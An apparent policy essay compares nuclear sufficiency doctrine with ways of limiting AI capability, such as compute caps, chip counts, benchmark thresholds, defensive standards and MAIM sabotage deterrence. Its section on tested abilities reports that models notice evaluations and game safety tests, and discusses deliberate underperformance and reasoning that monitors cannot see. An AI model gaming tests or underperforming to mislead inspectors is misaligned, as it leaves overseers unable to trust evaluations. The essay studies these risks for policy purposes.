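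Six days after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits only as long as the United States did. American and Russian officials had reportedly discussed a six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi, though only Moscow confirmed the discussion. By late September the Kremlin's spokesman was complaining that talks on a new treaty should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

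On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping held a three-way summit in Shenzhen. They reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, without giving a date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They announced no talks on reducing weapons. Putin acknowledged that the declaration was not binding and set no ambitious goals.

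The Pentagon, meanwhile, began a review of nuclear strategy in the spring. Several contributors to *Trump's nuclear review* (Creedon, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), an article Payne co-wrote, had recommended one. When Colby and the head of Strategic Command previewed it in August, they spoke mostly about smaller weapons for regional wars. NBC News reported that the review would give less weight to damage limitation. Neither man said whether the deployed strategic force would grow, a decision the Biden administration had also put off.

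Congress has gone further, ordering the Pentagon to plan for putting more warheads on Minuteman missiles and paying to reopen missile tubes on the Ohio-class submarines. The Navy had closed four tubes on each of its 14 boats to comply with New START, so reopening them all would make room for 56 more missiles. If the Navy fills them, the United States could pass the old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and Lavrov has said that Russia would then stop observing the limits too.

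## Does AI capability reach a point where more adds little?

A stable limit on AI, like one on nuclear weapons, depends on there being a point beyond which more adds little. Extra warheads aimed at Soviet cities eventually added little because the list of cities was short and fairly fixed, but this was not true of warheads aimed at silos, because Moscow could keep building more silos. People use AI for thousands of purposes, and extra capability eventually adds little for only some of them.

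### Flaws, hackers and researchers

More AI capability eventually adds little to the search for security flaws in a program that nobody edits, because the program has a finite number of them. Suppose there are 100, and an AI system finds half of the remaining flaws each time it searches. The first search finds 50, the next finds 25, and after seven searches fewer than one is left on average. A more capable system would finish sooner, but it could not find more than 100 flaws.

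In practice nobody knows how many flaws a program contains, but testers can estimate the total by comparing two independent searches. If one finds 40 flaws, the other finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists, the total is probably about 100 (40 × 50 ÷ 20). Two AI models with similar training will tend to miss the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. Programmers also keep changing most important software, and the changes introduce new flaws.

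The arithmetic changes when an attacker and a defender both search the program. Suppose the defender gets there first and repairs some share of the 100 flaws, and the attacker then looks for the rest. If the two searches are independent, the attacker is left with this many usable flaws:

| Share of flaws the attacker can find | Defender repairs none | Defender repairs 50% | Defender repairs 90% | Defender repairs 99% |
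|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 90 | 45 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 99 | 50 | 10 | 1 |

An excellent attacker has fewer flaws to use against a strong defender than a mediocre attacker has against a mediocre defender. When the attacker improves from 90 to 99 per cent, the gain is small in every column. When the defender makes the same improvement, the number of usable flaws falls from nine to one, though one may be enough for an attacker. The last flaws in a program may also be the most valuable to find, unlike the last Soviet cities on the list, which were the least worth attacking.

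Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks, and that the difficulty in cyber defence is now patching them fast enough. A defender with a long queue of repairs gains little from a model that is better at finding flaws, though an attacker with the same model could gain a lot.

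Research that improves the next AI model has no finite list of tasks to complete. In the LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) contrasted Go with mathematics. Go is a contest between people, so professionals can keep playing each other however strong the machines become, whereas a theorem stays proved and mathematicians can build on it. AI research accumulates in the same way, and a better model can also help to build the next one.

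Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Any one piece of code has a maximum speed, so this test is a bounded task. But faster training lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips, and they will keep writing new code.

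### When a test runs out

A model that scores nearly 100 per cent on a test may still have a lot to gain in the ability the test was meant to measure. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. Each has an answer that a computer can check, and Epoch keeps nearly all of them private. In July 2025 the best model solved three problems out of 48, or 6.3 per cent, according to Wolf (2025), *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. Later OpenAI models reached 13 per cent (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*) and then 38 per cent (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026 OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 97.6 per cent for the model.

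Part of the rise came from repairs to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 12 of the tier's original 50 problems in June 2026 and removed seven. A faulty answer key can count a correct answer as wrong, so the earlier scores were probably too low. A score of 97.6 per cent on the repaired test means solving 40 of the 41 private problems. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has seen many of the problems, which might have helped its models. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 per cent of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had not seen and 25 per cent of those it had.

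Epoch AI had already published a harder test. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (1 September 2026) describes its 68 previously unsolved problems, all connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3 per cent, and four other leading models solved none. Within the same month, Astra scored almost 100 per cent on an easier mathematics test. With larger budgets and repeated attempts it solved three more of the Erdős problems, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, against roughly $20,000 for the official run.

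The 3 per cent understates the model's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be much more work than finding it. One earlier AI proof took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. By 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines that release. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372, of which it counted 63 per cent as full solutions. Those full solutions cover about 6 per cent of the 4,000 problems, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000 each. The following month a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. These results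 are extraordinary, but most of the 4,000 problems remain unsolved.

OpenAI's hacking tests show a similar gap. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that those older flaws might have been in the models' training data, so it built a version from flaws of the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39 per cent. The previous model had scored 78.5 per cent on the old version and 5.5 per cent on the new one. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own office work. None met the standard it sets for employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, although two had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capability.

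A low score on a hard test does not show that more ability would be worth having. A government might gain nothing from solving the other 66 Erdős problems. McNamara's analysts could plot a curve of damage to cities against warheads because they had decided what the warheads were for, but a mathematics score is not tied to any such purpose.

### Error and usefulness

AI companies train larger models partly because of scaling laws, regularities that OpenAI researchers described in 2020. When a developer uses more compute, and enlarges the model and its training data to match, the model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve. Part of the error is a floor that no model can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest follows approximately this formula, where C is the compute used in training and k and b are constants:

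error above the floor = k × C^(−b)

With b at 0.05, close to OpenAI's early estimates, ten times as much compute cuts this error by about 11 per cent. A hundred times as much cuts it by about 21 per cent, and a thousand times by about 29 per cent. Halving the error takes about a million times the compute (2^20). Anyone who read this curve as McNamara read his would conclude that extra compute stopped being worth buying long ago.

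But people don't buy AI models to predict text. They want them to finish jobs, and most jobs have many steps. If a model makes a mistake at each step with probability e, and any mistake ruins the job, its chance of finishing n steps is (1 − e)^n:

| Chance of a mistake at each step | Job of 10 steps | Job of 100 steps | Job of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 1% | almost 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | almost 0 |
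| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

As a model makes fewer mistakes, it goes from useless to dependable at a 100-step job over a fairly narrow range of error rates. Further improvement then adds almost nothing on that job, but by then a 1,000-step job has started to become possible. So although the returns flatten for each job, they don't flatten overall as long as somebody wants longer jobs done.

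The table is only an illustration, because real systems can notice and correct their mistakes and nobody has a reliable formula for converting text-prediction error into mistakes per step. But the measured trend does look like the table. Anthropic's essay reports that in March 2024 its models could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, rising to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that.

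Using more compute to run a finished model can also improve its answers, but the returns diminish quickly. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project in which experts grade AI solutions to research problems in mathematics, gave five systems ten problems. GPT-6 Astra alone answered seven correctly for $36. ProofCouncil, a more elaborate system that uses Astra, answered nine for $1,888. The first seven answers therefore cost about $5 each, and the two additional answers cost over $900 each. In the previous round, ProofCouncil had spent $3,200 and answered seven. A better underlying model had since improved the results and lowered the cost. American planners had no similar way to increase the returns from more warheads, because they could not add to the list of Soviet cities.

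### What might slow the gains

Anthropic's essay describes a future in which the trend stalls. More compute and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Chip factories, power grids or the connections between chips might also fail to keep up. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely, because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same rising curve. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and a rising curve looks much the same early on whether or not it later flattens. There is little public evidence about whether good training data is running short, because companies treat their data as a trade secret.

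Bottlenecks inside the companies are easier to see. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, where AI writes most of the code. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has argued that work other than coding may limit the gains from faster coding, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree. If half of researchers' time goes on work that AI cannot speed up, having AI do the other half instantly would only double the pace of research.

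A gentler assumption is that researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments matter equally, and that more of one can partly make up for less of the other. In the simplest model of this kind, speeding up labour alone raises the pace of research by the square root of the speed-up. The two assumptions soon give very different results:

| AI speeds up labour by | Pace of research if half the work cannot speed up | Pace of research under the square-root model |
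|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 2 times | 10 times |

Under the first assumption, AI capability reaches a "flat of the curve" where more of it adds little to research, and a company could get there soon. Under the square-root model, each gain is harder to get than the last, but there is no ceiling.

Researchers also disagree about how much faster people must work to double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic's staff had estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and in April 2026 the company thought that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times that. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put the required speedup at about fivefold.

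### The latest measurements

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement, which is that scores on an index combining many tests grew 1.9 times as fast as before. Other analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

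In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the assessment, sets out what doubling the pace of progress would imply. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If each normally contributes one unit a year and compute stays at one, better methods must contribute three for the total to double to four. Under the square-root model, tripling the pace of research takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range was four to nine times, but she raised her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need ever more help to keep up the new pace. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

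If Cotra is right that better methods are now arriving two to three times as fast, Anthropic has already reached or passed the twofold ceiling that applies when half the work cannot speed up. Either the share of work that AI cannot speed up is much less than half, or METR's estimate is too high. The second is plausible, since the estimates go down to 1.1, but other data support the first. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude did none of the work with full autonomy, and Claude models produced the ratings.

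Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when AI still wrote very little of the companies' code. Epoch noted that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Gains from a new training method may run out. METR itself thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

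The measurements also come mostly from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Such tasks are a weaker test of choosing which problems to work on, where Anthropic still sees large gaps between its models and people. The models show some signs of improvement. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, asked its models for a next step, and had a separate model judge whether the researcher's choice or the model's was better. The best model's choice won 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher was already making a mistake, the test cannot show that the models have better judgement than researchers in general.

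METR saw no obvious bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers go faster.

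## Could a sufficient level of AI capability be defined and checked?

A government can decide that it has enough AI for some purpose even if the gains from AI in general show no sign of levelling off. It would need something to measure, and for an agreement with a rival, both sides would have to be able to check it. Nuclear planners counted delivered warheads. For AI, the main candidates are training compute, chips, test results, the number of months by which a country leads its rival, the ability to defend against attack, and the ability to disable a rival's project.

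Most existing thresholds are safety ceilings, levels of capability that somebody judges too dangerous to pass, or to pass without precautions. A sufficiency level is one beyond which more brings the holder little benefit. Stopping at a ceiling means giving up something worth having, so rivals will want proof that the holder has stopped, whereas little is lost by stopping at a sufficiency level. McNamara meant his 400 delivered warheads as a sufficiency level, while the ABM Treaty put a ceiling on defences that both governments might otherwise have gone on building.

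A stable nuclear limit required diminishing returns from additional weapons, an accepted estimate of the loss that would deter a rival, forces that the rival could not eliminate, and people willing to judge their forces by this measure instead of comparing them with the rival's. For AI, the second condition becomes an accepted estimate of how much capability a purpose requires, and the third becomes a capability that nobody else can take away.

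### Training compute

Legislators who want a numerical limit have mostly chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic" risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and gives its developer extra duties. Bertuzzi (2026), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, wrote in April that this threshold reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier and that tens of models would soon pass it. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the European Commission had not committed to one. Amendments that took effect in July gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcing the Act, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

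American lawmakers set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). New York adopted its RAISE Act in December 2025, and an amendment the following March brought it close to California's law (IAPP, *The new frontier*). A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, uses the same threshold and adds penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill was still a proposal in July, when Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called it the best federal framework so far but harmful on balance as written, because it would override so many state AI laws.

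The European and Californian laws place more duties on companies that train larger models but do not stop them from doing so. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* mentions a worry that companies will stay just under the threshold to avoid these duties.

A fixed cap on operations also loosens with time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. If the number needed falls threefold each year, then after two years the cap allows an ability that once took nine times as many operations. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a threefold yearly fall, but inferred it from the falling price of running models rather than measuring training directly. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compared the cheapest models to reach each level of ability and got a much higher rate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood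 driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

| Yearly fall in the operations needed | What a fixed cap allows after two years | What a cap of 10^25 must become to allow no more than at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times as much | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 9 times as much | 1.1 × 10^24 |
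| 10 times | 100 times as much | 10^23 |
| 50 times | 2,500 times as much | 4 × 10^21 |
| 60 times | 3,600 times as much | 2.8 × 10^21 |

By Ho's best guess, a model trained at the European threshold a year from now would be as capable as one trained today with 10^26 operations, the American threshold. A regulator who wanted to hold capability constant would have to keep lowering the cap without knowing how fast. After two years, the caps implied by the two ends of Ho's range would differ by a factor of 625.

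Ho thinks the evidence behind all these estimates is poor and much of the gain comes from better training data. Part of that is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In an early example, a small language model kept 97 per cent of a larger one's abilities using 3 per cent of the computing. A cap is therefore weakest against a country that is catching up, which can train its own models on the outputs of existing ones. But Ho also cites experiments in which the gains from better designs grew with the size of the training run. If that holds for the largest models, a strict cap would slow some of the progress that makes the cap less effective.

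Training compute fails the first condition for a sufficiency level, because nobody chose the thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations on the grounds that more would add little. It is also hard for rivals to check, because they can't tell from a finished model how many operations went into training it. Inspectors would have to see the developer's records or monitor the data centre during training.

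### Chips and data centres

Chips are easier to count, partly because the large data centres that hold them use a great deal of electricity and give off heat. Two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced systems, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), so inspectors would have few governments to deal with.

Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, relies on such a count. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. They would pause in 2035 at the level of the best human experts and resume in 2040. In the economist Gan's summary (*Agreements Have a Clock*, 2026), each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips, audit data centres and allow training only in the audited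 ones. The pause is a limit set for safety, since both countries would expect to gain from going further.

The number of chips puts only a loose limit on what a country can train. Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, use this formula:

operations = chips × seconds of training × top speed of each chip × share of top speed achieved

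They assume that Nvidia's H100 chip has a top speed of 2 × 10^15 operations a second and runs at 55 per cent of that speed. About 350 of these chips could then perform 3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. Malagon and colleagues took 50,000 chips as the most a country could import under the American export rules of January 2025, which Washington has since rescinded. At the same rate, 50,000 chips could perform about 4 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, four times the American legal threshold. The formula probably overstates the chip's output, because it uses the speed for low-precision arithmetic, but a quarter of that output would still reach the threshold.

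Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability every year, so counting computation becomes a less reliable way to limit capability. At Ho's rate of tenfold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 3 × 10^24 in about a year and a half. About 350 chips could do that much, and that many are easy to hide. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that dangerous models may eventually fit on small clusters that nobody monitors, and that controlling AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough.

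A count also does not show how the chips are used, since the same chips can answer customers' questions, train new models and run safety research. Inspectors who look closely enough to tell these uses apart might also learn military and commercial secrets. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests building the checks into the hardware, so that a country could prove that its AI development obeys a particular rule without revealing everything else. That would help governments verify an agreed ceiling, but it would not help them decide what the ceiling should be.

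Chips are the candidate most similar to missile launchers, and they have the same faults. A larger number looks better to voters whether or not it serves a purpose, and an enemy can bomb the buildings that house them.

### Tested abilities

Tests measure what a model can do, which is closer to what governments care about. AI companies use them to set thresholds in their safety frameworks, the documents that say which abilities call for stronger precautions. Anthropic has thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. It had changed both by August 2026, according to the contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). A rival government can hardly rely on a threshold that a company can change by itself, even though the company may have good reasons to change it, as McNamara's analysts did when they redefined Soviet industry.

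In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of the companies asked for something firmer, calling on the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, assessed their case and recommended that countries with national AI institutes work together on ways to verify limits. Pacing is also a safety ceiling, because the employees are concerned that automated research would be dangerous, not that it would be useless.

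The length of task a model can finish might be a better way to define sufficiency, because users can say what length they need. But a government could hardly set one length for a whole country, because someone will usually want a longer task done.

Anyone who relies on tests has to trust the results, and that is getting harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study. Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models, according to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety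 tests* (2026).

A model can notice a test without cheating on it. Anthropic's own audits found that in 43 per cent of transcripts, the model's internal state connected the idea of being tested with a choice it made. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic said little or nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse. Without that information, an outsider does not know in which direction to correct the result.

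Inspectors could look for deliberate underperformance by reading a model's written reasoning. But according to 凤凰网's account of the AISI study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, and it did so without writing any working. The previous best for any model was about six minutes. AISI still considers monitoring written reasoning useful, especially for misbehaviour that needs long reasoning.

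Unreliable tests do the most damage to agreements between rivals, because a government that has promised to stay below a ceiling has a reason to understate its models' capability and could train a model to fail the inspectors' questions. A company testing whether its own model is good enough for a job wants an accurate result. American analysts who used satellites to photograph Soviet silos did not have to worry that the silos would appear smaller when observed.

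### A lead measured in months

Officials and AI companies often describe their lead over a rival in months. Some people think a lead of a few months could be decisive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the investor and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued that during very rapid progress "mere months" might separate roughly human-level systems from far stronger ones.

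A lead cannot be a stopping point for both countries, because they cannot both be ahead. The Joint Chiefs proposed that the United States should come out of a nuclear war relatively better off, and Soviet negotiators would have had the same objection to that. One country can still adopt a lead as its private standard, but then how much capability it needs depends on its rival's progress.

It is also unclear who leads and by how much. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on a general index of ability, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. American and Soviet officials had the same kind of choice between measures when they compared their arsenals by warheads or by throw weight.

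Gan separates two things that people tend to call a lead. The lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. In Gan's example the lag is six months but the catch-up time is twelve, because the follower at first gets 81 per cent of its progress by picking up the leader's methods, and that help fades as the gap closes. A leader that pauses therefore has longer than its lag before the follower catches up.

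The follower's catch-up time shrinks during a pause if both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speeds up with its square root. After two years, each country has 16 times the computing power and could do research four times as fast. The follower's catch-up time has fallen from 12 months to 5.7 months, although neither country has advanced its AI.

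This matters because each government will accept a pause only if it could restart in time after catching the other cheating. As the time shortens, the inspections needed to deter cheating become more expensive, until they cost more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example that happens when the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months. The table shows when that point comes:

| Assumption | The agreement can hold until |
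|---|---|
| Starting case | month 18.9 |
| Both countries also do matched safety research that the other can verify | month 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | month 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | it never holds |

The pause in Plan A would last 60 months. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions about what each government values, so month 18.9 is too uncertain to plan around. The more robust general result is that if chips keep accumulating, the same gap in ability gives less and less warning, so a ceiling on ability works better with a limit on chips. By comparison, McNamara had counted on three or four years' warning of a new Soviet weapon.

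### Enough to defend

Under a defensive standard, a country would have enough AI when it could repair flaws in its software faster than attackers could exploit them. No government has formally adopted this standard. It resembles Gorbachev's reasonable sufficiency, and it has a clear advantage over aiming for a lead, because two countries can both be well defended.

The sufficient level depends on which models attackers can use, and some of those are publicly available. Woodward and Rogoyski describe British and American tests of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. The evaluators had switched off the American models'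 safeguards, so ordinary users could not have done as well with those models, whereas criminals can download and run Kimi K3 themselves.

One reasonable definition of enough would therefore be the ability to withstand an attacker who has the best freely available model. That standard rises whenever somebody releases a better model, but a defender can download and test each release and does not have to guess what rivals keep secret. A country that fears a secret attack from Washington or Beijing would need a higher standard.

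Much of the defence needs no advanced AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI-assisted attacks seen so far used familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and unpatched software. Like Anthropic, they think the immediate problem may be repairing flaws fast enough. A defender with that problem gains most from a model that can write and check the repairs.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that a better model may bring no benefit if a weaker one is sufficient for the task, and that a fast or cheap model may beat a more capable one if the contest depends on speed or on the number of attempts. A defensive standard based on a test score would not account for this. The time between finding a flaw and repairing it is a better measure, though how short it needs to be depends on the attacker.

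Defensive sufficiency is hard to prove to a rival, because a model that finds flaws to repair them can also find them for an attack. Soviet generals who planned to repeat the battle of Kursk could also say that they were defending their country. The paper on hardware guarantees considers letting a state prove that its AI serves only defence, but admits that "defence" is hard to define. It asks, for example, which strikes on an enemy's weapons would still count as defensive.

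### The ability to disable a rival's project

The best-known attempt to borrow from assured destruction is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the center's own summary in the AI Safety Newsletter, a country that builds superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it keeps control of the system, and would endanger everybody if it loses control. Rivals are worse off in both cases, so they are likely to threaten or carry out sabotage, such as cyberattacks on the project. A government that knows this may decide not to try to build superintelligence.

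MAIM contains both a safety ceiling and a sufficiency level. The ceiling is its main red line, which Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors without people. The sufficiency level is the ability to see a rival's project and disable it. A country with that ability would not need the best AI to be safe from the rival, and once it could reliably stop the project, further means of sabotage would add little. The list of targets is short because there are few large data centres, just as McNamara's list of cities was short.

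Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anybody. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argued that a government loses about as much by halting its own programme as by having it sabotaged, since it loses the programme either way. To see the strength of this objection, suppose that finishing a project would cost C, that success would be worth G, and that sabotage stops the project with probability p. A government that considers only these sums will go ahead whenever (1 − p) × G is greater than C. If success is worth 20 times the cost, sabotage must work more than 95 per cent of the time to deter the government, and if success is worth 100 times the cost, it must work more than 99 per cent of the time.

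Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in a magazine that Hendrycks edits. They want rivals to escalate in steps, beginning with minor disruption. A government that pressed on would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would reveal its intentions, which would justify stronger measures against it. In terms of the calculation, they want to raise C. This is plausible against a government with modest hopes, but less convincing against one that expects success to give it control of the world, which Hendrycks and Khoja say superintelligence might offer.

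The red line drew criticism too. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years. Even a recursion that long leaves rivals less time than its length suggests. In Gan's model, which uses the AI Futures Project's figures, going from AI that automates engineering work to AI that surpasses human experts in every field takes 18 months. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half takes three, so a rival that waited for clear evidence might have only those three months to react.

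Others objected that nobody has drawn the red lines precisely. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague lines can deter, and that no enemy has tested exactly how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. But American governments have had decades to persuade others that such a line exists. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that leaders must already believe in MAIM for it to work, and that someone may not have "got the word". It also argues that cyberattacks might not always do enough damage.

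Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence and found it less reliable, because a country might not know who had sabotaged it or be able to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja say this objection doesn't apply, since the sabotage comes before the danger and needs no retaliation. They are right about the logic, but it makes MAIM more like a first strike than a second strike, with the same pressure to act early. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that an AI race will make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, and a plan for sabotage would add another reason to move first. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, and that agreed steps and inspections would reduce it.

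MAIM can be a stable limit only if the projects stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja ask governments not to protect their data centres in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation, much as the ABM Treaty left cities open to missiles. A government could break that understanding by dispersing its chips or moving them underground. As better methods reduce the number of chips needed, the list of targets would grow longer and less certain. MAIM would then be more like targeting missile silos than cities.

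### Levels for countries outside the race

Malagon and colleagues have proposed the clearest sufficiency level for states, in a study of Brazil and Mexico. They define a "strategically sufficient model" as one that is less capable than the most advanced systems but performs well enough in education, legal reasoning, administrative work and the local language. They put the minimum at 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the European threshold. The hardware and electricity would cost $8–14 million with H100 chips, or $19–32 million with an older chip. Both are below the $52 million they considered affordable, based on one year's spending on a Mexican internet programme. The cost estimates leave out staff, data and failed attempts.

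This level starts from a purpose, as a sufficiency level should, and it becomes easier to reach as training methods improve. At Ho's tenfold rate, Brazil could train an equally good model a year later with a tenth of the computing. The same improvements weaken a ceiling of 10^25 operations, because developers can train more capable models within it.

The number is less well supported than the definition. Malagon and colleagues took it from DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that came close to the best American ones on a general index, and did not test whether a smaller model could do the same public work. McNamara may have taken his percentages from his list of cities in a similar way.

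Anton Leicht, a policy analyst, approached the question through chips. Leicht, in *Datacenter Delusions*, describes four levels that a country might aim for, without putting a number on any of them. The last column is an inference from what each level requires:

| Aim | What it takes | Does the level stay still? |
|---|---|---|
| Run the most sensitive or urgent services at home | Secure data centres for a known list of uses | Mostly, because the government can write the list |
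| Run all the country's AI at home | Enough chips for the whole economy | No, because demand keeps changing |
| Train specialised models, for example for the armed forces | Possibly a small number of the newest chips | Partly |
| Train models that match the world's best | As many chips as possible and scarce experts | No, because the leaders keep moving |

Leicht found that most middle-sized powers were planning to buy between 100,000 and 500,000 H100 chips or their equivalent without aiming at any of these levels. A fifth aim, to sell computing power as oil states sell oil, is relative from the start because it depends on a country's share of world supply. Leicht suggested about 5 per cent as a rough guide, and expected EU and French projects to reach perhaps 2 per cent by early 2027.

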